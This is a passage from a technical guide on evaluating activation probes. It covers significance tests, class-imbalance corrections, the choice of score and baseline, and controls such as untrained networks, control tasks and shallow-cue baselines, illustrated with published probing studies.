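is roughly a standard normal variable, and values above 2 are unlikely to be luck. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. When g + l is small, it is better to compute the exact probability for g + l coin flips.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 test examples have label 0, and a probe correctly labels 20 of the ones but mislabels 5 zeros. Its accuracy is 91.5%, against 90% for always guessing 0. The probe and the constant guess differ on only 25 examples, and the probe is right on 20 of them. This gives z = (20 − 5)/√25 = 3, and 25 fair coin flips split at least this unevenly only about 0.4% of the time. The two accuracies alone wouldn't be convincing evidence, because the 1.5-point difference is only about 1.6 times the standard error of 0.95 points.

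For Charton's elliptic curves, the paired test is less favourable to the transformer. It was right on 88.7% of the 4,960 rank-1 curves, so it missed about 560 that the constant guess got right. To reach 49.9% accuracy overall, it must have been right on about 590 curves of other ranks, which the constant guess got wrong. The difference of about 30 gives z ≈ 30/√1150 ≈ 0.9, so the transformer's lead could easily be luck.

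Its predictions still contain some information about rank. It assigned rank 0 to 14.6% of the curves with rank 0, but to at most 11.3% of those with rank 1, because it classified the other 88.7% correctly. With thousands of curves of each kind, that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Several targets at once

Many studies train one probe per target, such as one for each cell of a Sudoku grid, and report an average accuracy. The matching baseline is the average of the separate majority rates. If target t has nₜ test examples and majority rate mₜ, and the reported accuracy pools all the examples, the baseline is

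M = Σ nₜmₜ / Σ nₜ.

If the study gives every target equal weight, so should the baseline.

Pooling the labels of several targets before finding the most common label can make the baseline too low. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 999, 10% are divisible by 10 and 90% are at least 100. If these are the two yes/no targets, half of the pooled labels are "yes", which gives a baseline of 50%. But always answering "no" for the first target and "yes" for the second is right 90% of the time, so two probes that average 80% do worse than guessing without the activations. Pooling can never raise the baseline, by the same inequality as before, with the identity of the target in place of the activation.

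The baseline also has to be calculated from the examples used in each test. Of the refusals and wrong answers in Kazei's data, 73.2% are wrong answers. That share falls to 62.6% for questions about events after the model's training data ended, so a test on only those questions needs the lower baseline.

Exact match counts a prediction as correct only if every target is right, so its baseline is the share of numbers with the most common combination of labels. In the example with two targets, that combination is "no, yes", which holds for 81% of the numbers.

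Labels from the same input aren't independent. A thousand Sudoku grids give 81,000 cell labels, but using n = 81,000 in the standard error could make it several times too small. Computing one average score per grid and measuring how much these averages vary is safer. A permuted-label test should reassign each grid's 81 labels as a block.

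## How should a probe be trained and scored when classes are unequal?

When one class is much more common than the others, a probe can find real information about a feature and still barely beat the majority-class baseline. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, recall an early case with mammography data in which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, but always predicting the majority class would have scored 97.68%.

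When classes are unequal, researchers usually give the rare class more weight in training, replace accuracy with another score, or do both. Either change can alter the correct baseline, and comparing against the wrong baseline can make an informative probe look useless.

### One probe at two thresholds

Suppose the feature is whether a whole number is divisible by 10, which is true of 10% of numbers. A linear probe gives each number a score s. For simplicity, let the scores be normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, where the mean is 1 for multiples of 10 and 0 for other numbers.

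The classes overlap heavily, but the score is informative. A random multiple's score minus a random non-multiple's score is normal with mean 1 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(1/√2) = 0.76, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is the AUROC.

To turn the score into a yes/no prediction, we need a threshold. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a number with score s is a multiple of 10 are

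log(0.1/0.9) + s − ½ = s − 2.70.

The first term comes from the class shares, and s − ½ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities. The odds are even at s = 2.70, so this threshold gives the highest accuracy. If the classes were equally common, the first term would be zero and the best threshold would be 0.5, halfway between the means.

| Threshold | Multiples found, of 1,000 | Others mislabelled, of 9,000 | Accuracy |
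|---|---|---|---|
| 2.70 | 45 | 31 | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 691 | 2,777 | 69.1% |

With the first threshold, the probe almost always predicts "no", and its accuracy is barely above the majority rate of 90%. With the second, it identifies most of the multiples, but its accuracy is 21 points below the majority rate. Both rows use the same scores, so the accuracy differs because of the threshold, not because of the information in the scores.

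### Class weights and resampling

The probe's threshold depends largely on how it is trained. Logistic regression trained on the natural class frequencies learns an intercept that includes log(0.1/0.9), so it predicts "yes" only above 2.70.

Class weights change this by multiplying each example's loss by

w_c = N / (k·n_c),

where N is the number of training examples, k the number of classes and n_c the number of examples in class c. This is the "balanced" setting in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, as a message in the mailing-list thread *question about class_weights in LogisticRegression* (2017) explains. With 1,000 multiples among 10,000 numbers, each multiple gets a weight of 5 and every other number a weight of 0.56, so both classes have a total weight of 5,000. All the weights together still add up to N, which keeps the balance between the loss and the L2 penalty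 roughly as it was.

The weights multiply the odds by 5/0.56 ≈ 9, which adds log 9 ≈ 2.20 to the intercept. The log-odds become s − 0.5, so the threshold moves to s = 0.5. With more than two classes, weighting adds log w_c to the score of each class c.

Class weights change only the intercept if the logistic model fits the data well. If it fits badly, they can also change the probe's direction, because they change which errors count most in the loss. Class weights have little effect when a probe has more coordinates than examples and a weak penalty, because such a probe fits every training example almost perfectly and leaves hardly any errors to weight.

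Resampling balances the data instead of the loss:

- **Undersampling** discards random examples of the common class until the classes are equal. In the example, this removes 8,000 of the 10,000 numbers.
- **Oversampling** repeats examples of the rare class. Using every multiple nine times gives the same loss as class weights, up to a constant factor.
- **SMOTE** creates new rare examples by choosing a random point on the line between a rare example and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class.

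Undersampling and oversampling shift the intercept by log 9, as class weights do. SMOTE also changes the shape of the rare class, because points between two examples are less spread out than the examples. If SMOTE paired examples at random, the new points would have two thirds of the original variance. It pairs nearest neighbours instead, which are closer together, so less variance is lost, but in hundreds of dimensions the difference may be slight.

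Any resampling must come after the split into training and test sets, because otherwise copies of the same example can end up in both. Intharah and colleagues randomly sampled 300 applications of SMOTE and estimate that 37% of applications make this mistake.

### Does balancing help a probe find more?

Moving the intercept doesn't change the ranking of the examples, so balancing should leave AUROC roughly unchanged. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this with logistic regression on simulated patients. Models trained on the original data never had a lower median AUROC than models trained after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

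The balanced models overestimated the probability of the rare class by about as much as the formula predicts. The researchers measured how far the log-odds had to move to be right on average. When 10% of patients had the condition, the median correction was −2.1 or lower, compared with the formula's −log 9 = −2.20. When 1% had it, the median correction was −4.5 or lower, compared with the formula's −4.60.

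They also trained models on real data to diagnose ovarian tumours, about a fifth of which were malignant. Without balancing, the models found about 30% of the malignant tumours at a probability threshold of 0.5. Balancing raised this to around 70%, and so did lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-examines a range of published clinical prediction tasks and likewise concludes that moving the threshold can achieve many of the benefits credited to resampling.

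A researcher who needs correct probabilities can subtract log 9 from the intercept afterwards. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that this kind of correction works after undersampling but not after SMOTE, which fits the change in shape. Liu studied ensembles of decision trees, so the result may not carry over exactly to linear probes.

Another drawback of undersampling is that it discards data. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' hardest setting, it left about 25 patients with the condition and 25 without, each described by 24 variables. Logistic regression without a penalty sometimes failed to converge because a hyperplane separated the classes perfectly. This problem is usually more likely with probes, whose inputs have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

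The number of rare examples matters more than their share. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) compares datasets in which 2% of cases are positive. Having only 20 positives among 1,000 cases is a problem, 200 among 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether keeping the surplus of common examples improves a probe. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each number of positives, they compared a balanced training set with one that had many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows the average gain in AUROC from the extra negatives for the five best probes.

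| Positive examples | Spam | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.055 |
| 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.007 |

So a researcher with very few positives should keep all the negatives. The extra negatives probably help by showing how activations vary for reasons unrelated to the feature, so the probe can learn to ignore that variation. The gain didn't clearly carry over to a different kind of spam. With 1–10 positives, AUROC on text messages rose by 0.012, but the share of spam found at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 3 percentage points.

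Tyagi and Heimersheim used class weights for their linear probes and found that these worked better than sampling the classes at different rates. The sensible choice for most probing studies is therefore to keep all the data and either leave the class frequencies unchanged or use class weights.

### Scores that depend on the threshold

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of a probe's recall over the k classes, where recall is the share of a class's examples that the probe labels correctly. A rule that ignores the activations and picks class i with probability qᵢ has an expected recall of qᵢ for that class. These probabilities add up to 1, so every such rule has an expected balanced accuracy of 1/k, however unequal the classes are.

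In the example, balanced accuracy is 69.1% at a threshold of 0.5 but 52.1% at a threshold of 2.70, because the probe then finds only 4.5% of the multiples. Balanced accuracy therefore depends on the threshold, though not on the class shares in the test set. It can also hide large differences in accuracy between classes. Hebart, Görgen and Haynes (2015) point out in *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* that an average of 75% can mean 75% in both classes, or 100% in one and 50% in the other.

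Very rare classes make balanced accuracy noisy. Chau and colleagues' test set for the coefficient of q had only 10 twos, so misclassifying one of them lowers balanced accuracy by 3.3 points, while misclassifying a zero lowers it by about 0.01 points.

Hebart and colleagues also suggest d-prime, a measure from psychology, for classes of different sizes. It equals Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR), where TPR is the share of positives that the probe labels positive and FPR is the share of negatives that it labels positive. In the example, d-prime is 1 at both thresholds, equal to the distance between the class means, because the scores are normal with equal variances. With other distributions, d-prime can depend on the threshold too.

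**Macro F1** averages a different quantity over the classes. For each class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the examples that the probe correctly assigns to the class, FP those it wrongly assigns to it and FN those it misses. F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the class and is usually right when it predicts it.

If a rule that ignores the input assigns a share q of a large test set to a class whose true share is p, its F1 for that class is about 2pq/(p + q). The average F1 over k classes is highest, at 1/k, when q = p for every class. Always guessing the most common class scores lower, 0.47 in the example.

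The probe's macro F1 is 0.52 at the threshold of 2.70 and 0.56 at 0.5, but would reach 0.63 at about 1.35. Neither natural frequencies nor class weights produce that threshold. The mismatch gets worse as the rare class shrinks. If only 1% of examples were positive, thresholding the same scores at 0.5 would give a macro F1 of 0.43, while always guessing "no" would give 0.50. Macro F1, like accuracy, can therefore fall below its baseline even when the probe is informative.

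The **Matthews correlation** is the correlation between the predicted and true labels, both coded as 0 and 1:

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TN is the number of negatives that the probe labels correctly. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for blind guessing. A constant guess makes the formula 0/0, which software usually reports as 0. *Motor and sensory features successfully decode autism spectrum disorder* uses this score for unequal groups of patients because it takes both successes and errors into account.

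The Matthews correlation is harder to compare between datasets because it depends on how common each class is, even when the recalls are the same. In the example, it is 0.24 at a threshold of 0.5, but the same recalls would give 0.38 if the classes were equally common. At a threshold of 2.70, it is only 0.14.

### Scores that use the ranking or the probabilities

**AUROC** needs no threshold. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and its expected value doesn't depend on the class proportions. An uninformative probe scores 0.5 on average.

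AUROC therefore still worked for the Sudoku probes whose thresholds had drifted, but it can't detect information that the ranking doesn't reflect, such as the "country" feature in the puzzle network. It also compares only two classes at a time, so a ten-class target needs an average over several comparisons.

A large test set doesn't make AUROC precise if one class is tiny. For a probe without information, its standard error is

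√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. This is 0.03 with 100 positives and 900 negatives, but 0.13 with 5 positives and 95 negatives.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used AUROC to compare probes across very different class shares. They asked whether sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few components out of thousands, make probing easier in difficult conditions, including class imbalance. For 113 yes/no targets, they varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in 19 steps and kept the same share in the test set.

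At each step, they chose the method with the best validation score from a set of ordinary probing methods, including logistic regression and MLPs, then repeated the choice with sparse-autoencoder probes added to the set. Adding these probes gave no average improvement at any class share. Raw accuracy would have made the results hard to combine because its majority-class baseline falls from 95% to 50% and rises again over the 19 steps, while the AUROC baseline stays at 0.5.

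The **area under the precision–recall curve** (AUPRC) is the average precision over all levels of recall, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a formula that makes the relation to AUROC clear:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(y = 0) · E[FPR(t) / P(s > t)].

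In both lines, t is the score of a random positive example, and FPR(t) is the share of negatives with a higher score. If the scores carry no information about the class, FPR(t) equals P(s > t), so AUPRC equals the share of positives, which is 0.10 in the example. The example probe scores 0.29 but would score 0.75 if the classes were equally common, so AUPRC values are hard to compare between targets with different shares of positives.

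AUPRC gives more weight to errors among the highest scores because it divides by P(s > t). This is useful if someone will act only on the top of the list, whatever the class proportions. McDermott and colleagues show that AUPRC is not generally the better measure for unequal classes, although many researchers believe it is.

The two measures can rank probes differently. A second probe that ranked a fifth of the multiples of 10 above all other numbers, and ordered the rest at random, would have an AUPRC of 0.32, higher than the example probe's 0.29, but an AUROC of only 0.60. When testing whether activations contain a feature, there is usually no reason to give extra weight to the inputs that the probe scores highest, so AUROC is the better default. A high AUPRC with a modest AUROC is still worth investigating, because the network may encode the feature for only some inputs.

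**Cross-entropy** uses the probabilities themselves. Its baseline is the label entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is the cross-entropy of a guesser who gives every example the true class shares as its probabilities. With natural logarithms, H is 0.325 for a 90:10 target. The example probe trained on natural frequencies has a cross-entropy of 0.282, so it removes 13% of the label entropy. Its accuracy beats the majority rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

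Cross-entropy's weakness is that it is sensitive to badly calibrated probabilities. When trained with class weights, the same probe has a cross-entropy of 0.582 on the natural test data, much worse than the blind guesser's. Subtracting log 9 from the intercept brings the cross-entropy back to 0.282.

The full set of results for the example is:

| Score | Best without information | Natural frequencies | Class weights |
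|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 52.1% | 69.1% |
| Macro F1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AUPRC | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.325 | 0.282 | 0.582 |

### Matching the training, the score and the baseline

The training, the score and the baseline should all assume the same class shares. The main valid combinations are:

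| Training | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Accuracy | Majority rate |
| Natural frequencies | Cross-entropy | Label entropy |
| Class weights or resampling | Balanced accuracy | 1/k |
| Class weights or resampling | Class-weighted cross-entropy | log k |
| Either | AUROC | 0.5 |

The most damaging mistake is to compare the raw accuracy of a class-weighted probe with the majority rate. In the example, comparing 69.1% with 90% makes the probe look worse than useless. But the majority rate is the score for always answering "no", and class weights remove the advantage of doing that. A class-weighted probe that found nothing would tend to answer "yes" about half the time and score about 50%. The fair comparison is therefore between the probe's balanced accuracy, 69.1%, and 50%.

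The opposite mismatch, training on natural frequencies and scoring by balanced accuracy, is less misleading but understates what the probe has learned. The baseline is correct, at 1/k, but the threshold is wrong for balanced accuracy, so the example probe gets only 52.1%. The researcher can fix this without retraining by choosing a new threshold on the validation data.

The choice also affects how easily a test can detect the information. With 1,000 test numbers, the example probe's lead over the majority rate comes from finding four or five multiples while raising about three false alarms, so the lead could easily be luck. On the same numbers, a balanced accuracy of 69.1% is about seven standard errors above 50%.

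In *Probing Chemical Language Models*, Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026) probed models of molecules for 78 substructures, many of them rare. They reported macro F1 for both the probes and a baseline that always guesses the more common class. They found that undersampling the common class in training substantially improved the results. Some of that improvement may come from the threshold alone, since changing only the threshold in the 90:10 example raises macro F1 from 0.52 to 0.56. Also reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, would separate this effect from any improvement in how well the probe distinguishes the classes.

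*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies how the language model Qwen3-8B decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation, where speaking is right about 13% of the time. The paper uses AUROC as its main probe score because raw accuracy can understate the information in activations when classes are this unequal. Before the model reasoned about its decision, linear probes predicted it with an AUROC of 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. After the reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.98.

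In the same study, fine-tuning also shifted the language model's own decision threshold. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the model on examples of which 13%, 38% or 50% called for speaking, and tested each version at the natural 13%. Macro F1 was 0.46, 0.37 and 0.36 respectively. But the version trained on the 50% mixture had an AUROC of 0.66, about the same as the original model's 0.64, so it had mostly become too ready to speak rather than worse at recognising when to speak. The threshold shift may not explain the whole drop in macro F1, which fell from 0.54 in the original model to 0.46 even after training at the natural 13%.

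Even a matched baseline can be too low for a particular procedure. Mendi and Bent also trained probes to distinguish five kinds of situation that call for speaking, and scored them by balanced accuracy, for which the theoretical baseline, 1/k, is 0.20. With shuffled labels, the probes reached about 0.29. With the true labels, they scored 0.51 before the reasoning, well above both baselines, but only 0.34 at the end of it, which is 14 points above the theoretical baseline and about 5 above the shuffled-label one. The shuffled-label baseline should therefore use the same class weights and the same score as the real probe.

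## What must be checked before a high score counts as evidence?

When a probe clearly beats a matched baseline, neither luck nor class frequencies can explain its score, so the activations must contain information about the feature. This is unsurprising for a mathematical feature, because the input already determines its value. Researchers usually want to conclude that the network learned to compute the feature and uses it, but other explanations fit a high score equally well, and each needs its own control.

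| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The input already gives the feature away | The same probe on the input |
| Any network of this shape would do as well | The same probe on untrained copies |
| The probe memorises a label for each kind of input | Random labels for the same kinds, or a test on new kinds |
| A shallow cue, such as length, is enough | A predictor that receives only the cue |
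| The feature is decodable but the network ignores it | An intervention |

### Probing the input

Some features are easy to decode from the input itself. For example, some remainders of a number n depend only on its last few digits. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), a study of networks that fit their training data long before they generalise, linear probes decode these remainders perfectly from the digits, and also from a network with random weights. A perfect score on a trained network is therefore no evidence that it learned anything about them in training.

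The control is to run the same probe on the input, in the format the network receives. Suppose the feature is whether n is odd. A linear probe that receives n as a single number does little better than a coin flip, because odd and even numbers alternate. A linear probe that receives each digit as ten yes/no values, much as a network with digit tokens does, scores 100%. A researcher who used only the single number as a baseline would credit the network with working out whether n is odd, when its input tokens already provide that information.

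Sometimes no probe of the network can beat this control. A linear probe on the digits can already predict the carry c(2) perfectly, so showing that a network computed c(2) requires other evidence, such as the clusters and swaps in the study by Quirke and colleagues.

### Probing untrained copies

A layer with random weights can make a feature easier to decode than it was in the input. Each unit applies a nonlinear function to a random mixture of the inputs, and a linear probe can combine hundreds of these units. A few dozen random ReLU units are normally enough to make XOR linearly decodable. A probe on an untrained network can therefore score higher than a probe on the raw input, so researchers need to compare the trained network's score with both.

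Comparing a trained network with one untrained copy isn't enough, because the copy's score depends on its random weights. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed networks for brain-wave recordings and found that the scores of two random initialisations of the same network differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115. Differences of this size matter because, on one task, five of the six pretrained networks beat their untrained copies by only 0.032 to 0.065. On another task, three of the six did no better than their untrained copies.

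If a probe scores the same on a trained network as on its untrained copies, training did not make the feature more decodable, though the trained network may still use it.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well on unseen test examples by memorisation if it saw the same kinds of example in training. PermuFormer's parity probes, for instance, could have memorised "odd" or "even" for each of the 56 lengths.

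Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real tags, and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these random tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

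| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Stronger L2 penalties and fewer training examples could help too. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help consistently, although it was then the most popular way to regularise probes.

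A control task gives each word a random tag and, unlike the permuted-label baseline, keeps that tag the same in the test set, so a probe can score well by memorising the tags. Barez and colleagues present control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy and describe them as random labels for inputs. This baseline only works if the labels are attached to something that recurs. For PermuFormer, a researcher could assign each length a random 0 or 1. If the probe learned these labels as well as it learned parity, its parity score would not be evidence of a general parity direction.

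The alternative is to test on kinds of input that the probe never saw, for example by leaving some lengths out of the training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the characters in words, does this by putting no word in both the training and test sets. Selectivity is then uninformative, because no probe can predict random labels for unseen words. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the control probes had a negative R² on such splits, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

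### Can activations encode random labels?

Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe can learn a control task, since the network never saw the random labels. If so, a probe should learn random labels equally well from any activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this prediction on GPT-2, an early large language model, in *Probing via Prompting*.

| Probe and network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
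|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained GPT-2 | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 |
| Logistic regression, random weights | 38.8% | 35.8% | 3.1 |
| MLP, trained GPT-2 | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
| MLP, random weights | 47.9% | 45.7% | 2.2 |

When the researchers replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, accuracy on the random tags fell by 13 points for logistic regression and 24 for the MLP. This accuracy, and therefore selectivity, depends both on how easily the word can be identified from the activations and on how well the probe can memorise.

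The mixture can make selectivity negative. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning*, selectivity was negative for two grammatical properties that depend mainly on a word's context, because the word's identity was easier to decode than the property. Negative selectivity is therefore not evidence that a feature is absent.

Comparisons between layers have the same problem. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is plausible but doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better. Control tasks are most useful for comparing probes on the same activations, where word identity is equally available to every probe.

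### Description length

A rule usually takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this into a score. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. They can proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
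2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one with probability ½ costs 1 bit and one with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until no labels remain.

The total for a first block of size t₁ is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

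where the sum runs over the remaining examples and each p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A probe that needs many examples pays for its early mistakes even if it ends up very accurate.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
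| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but describing the random tags took almost twice as many bits. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another experiment, accuracy was 97.8% on a trained layer and 95.7% on an untrained one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

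In the PermuFormer example, encoding random labels for the lengths would take at least one bit on average for each new length, or at least 56 bits on average if every length occurs. A probe that had found a general parity direction would not need most of those bits, although it and a probe trained on the random labels might both end up 100% accurate.

Description length also needs a baseline that accounts for class frequencies. Voita and Titov report compression relative to a code that treats all classes as equally common. With a 90:10 split, a probe that learned only the class frequencies would appear to compress the labels about twofold, so label entropy is the better baseline.

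### Subgroups and random subsets

*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control in algebra. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set and follows a few rules. Examples are the integers modulo 100 under addition and permutations under composition. A subgroup is a smaller group inside it, such as the multiples of 5 modulo 100 or the even permutations. The researchers trained MLPs and transformers to combine two elements, without giving them explicit information about subgroups. They then trained linear probes to predict whether both elements belonged to a given subgroup.

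If a subgroup contains a share r of the group and the pairs are uniformly random, both elements belong to it with probability r². The majority rate is therefore 1 − r² for the subgroups they used:

| Subgroup | Share of the group | Both elements in it | Majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even permutations of five elements | 1/2 | 25% | 75% |
| Multiples of 5 modulo 100 | 1/5 | 4% | 96% |

A probe accuracy of 90% would be good for the even permutations and worse than a constant guess for the multiples of 5.

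The researchers also trained probes on random subsets of the same size that were not subgroups. These have the same majority rate and are just as easy to memorise. This comparison is especially useful for the MLPs, whose input has a separate coordinate for each possible element in each place. A linear probe on that input can identify any subset perfectly by giving each member a weight of 1 and setting the threshold at 1.5, so the raw-input baseline can't distinguish subgroups from random subsets. On the networks' activations, the probes generally did much better on subgroups, especially in later layers.

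Part of the difference might have come from the network's answer, because combining two members of a subgroup always gives another member. If the subgroup contains half the group, an answer outside it means that the two elements cannot both belong, while an answer inside it leaves an even chance that they do. A probe that detects only whether the answer is in the subgroup can be right ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75% of the time, which is exactly the majority rate. For a subgroup containing one fifth of the group, its accuracy is 96%, again the majority rate. Accuracy above the majority rate therefore requires some information about the two elements themselves. An AUROC above the chance level of 0.5 does not, because the answer alone yields 0.83 for a subgroup of half the group.

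The results varied considerably between training runs. Transformers that learned to compose permutations of five elements within 20 to 50 passes through the data showed no sign of encoding the even subgroup, while those that took more than 100 passes did. Some networks were highly accurate at the task even though probes trained on them scored close to chance. One network's probe score is therefore weak evidence about another network, even with the same architecture and data. The study also leaves open whether the networks use subgroup membership, because they were no more accurate on pairs from a subgroup than on other pairs and the study did not intervene on the activations.

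### Shallow cues

A probe can also score well by detecting something simpler that correlates with the label, such as the sum of the tens digits for the carry c(2). To measure this effect, one can shuffle the carry labels among addition problems whose tens digits have the same sum, then retrain the probe. Shuffling keeps the tens-digit sum as informative as before but removes the labels' link to the units digits. The best possible accuracy on the shuffled labels is 95.5%, so only the part of a score above this is evidence about the true carry.

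*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of shuffle for activations from a model's written reasoning, where the success rate depends on position in the text. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, which also preserves the effect of position. For running products of permutations of three elements, its control probes scored about 17.7%, the same as guessing the most common label at each position, while the real probes scored at least 93.8%.

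A cue can be so good that the probe adds nothing. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two Qwen3 language models, with four and eight billion parameters. They sampled continuations from many points in each solution to find the step after which almost none reached the correct answer. Then they trained probes to locate that step. Because it usually came late, they compared the probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L:

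predicted step = round(f · (L − 1)),

where they fitted the fraction f on other problems. On the smaller model, the probe trained to predict the step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, and the length rule in 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the larger model, a different probe scored 42.9% or 40.5%, depending on its inputs, against 50.3% for the rule.

The activations may still contain a little information beyond length, because averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. The labels were also noisy, because each point's label came from at most 16 continuations.

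The same study shows that the result can depend on the strength of the baseline. The researchers trained another probe to predict whether a solution's final answer was correct, and decided in advance that its AUROC had to exceed that of the best baseline without activations by 0.05. The probe scored 0.81. Decision trees given eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger one, so the probe missed the target. It would have passed if the only baseline had been logistic regression on the same features, which scored 0.75 and 0.74. A linear baseline isn't sufficient even for a linear probe, because a text cue may have a nonlinear effect.

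Adding the probe's score to the eleven features raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. A probe can match a baseline's score while using different information, so adding the probe's score to the features tests more directly whether the activations contain anything beyond the cue.

### Decodable quotients that the network doesn't pass on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, combined several of these controls with an intervention. They trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N in base B. The digit at position D, counting from 0 on the right, is

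y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B.

For example, 500 is 1·256 + 15·16 + 4, so its digits in base 16 are 1, 15 and 4, and the answer for D = 1 is 15. The networks correctly answered 99.83% of questions about pairs of N and B that were not in the training data.

One way to evaluate the formula is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Linear probes decoded the result of each step. The table also gives the R² of a linear regression on N, B and D themselves. Layer numbers start at 0.

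| Quantity | Best R² | Token and layer | R² from N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | D, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | 0.96 | D, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | 0.96 | D, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | First answer digit, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The raw-input baseline is weak here because it receives three plain numbers, whereas the network receives digit tokens. The untrained copies were a harder test. Darade and Thorat measured how much of the gap between the untrained R² and a perfect score training had closed:

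(R²_trained − R²_untrained) / (1 − R²_untrained).

Training closed 98% of the gap for B^D and 89% for the answer, which implies that the answer's untrained R² was about 0.45. Training closed at most 33% of the gap for the two quotients, and some intermediate values were almost as decodable before training as after.

Memorisation may explain part of the score for B^D. The probing data contained only ten bases, so B^D took at most 100 values, and the same values could appear in both the training and test folds. With 384 coordinates, a linear probe could memorise these values. Testing the probe on bases it had not seen would show whether it did.

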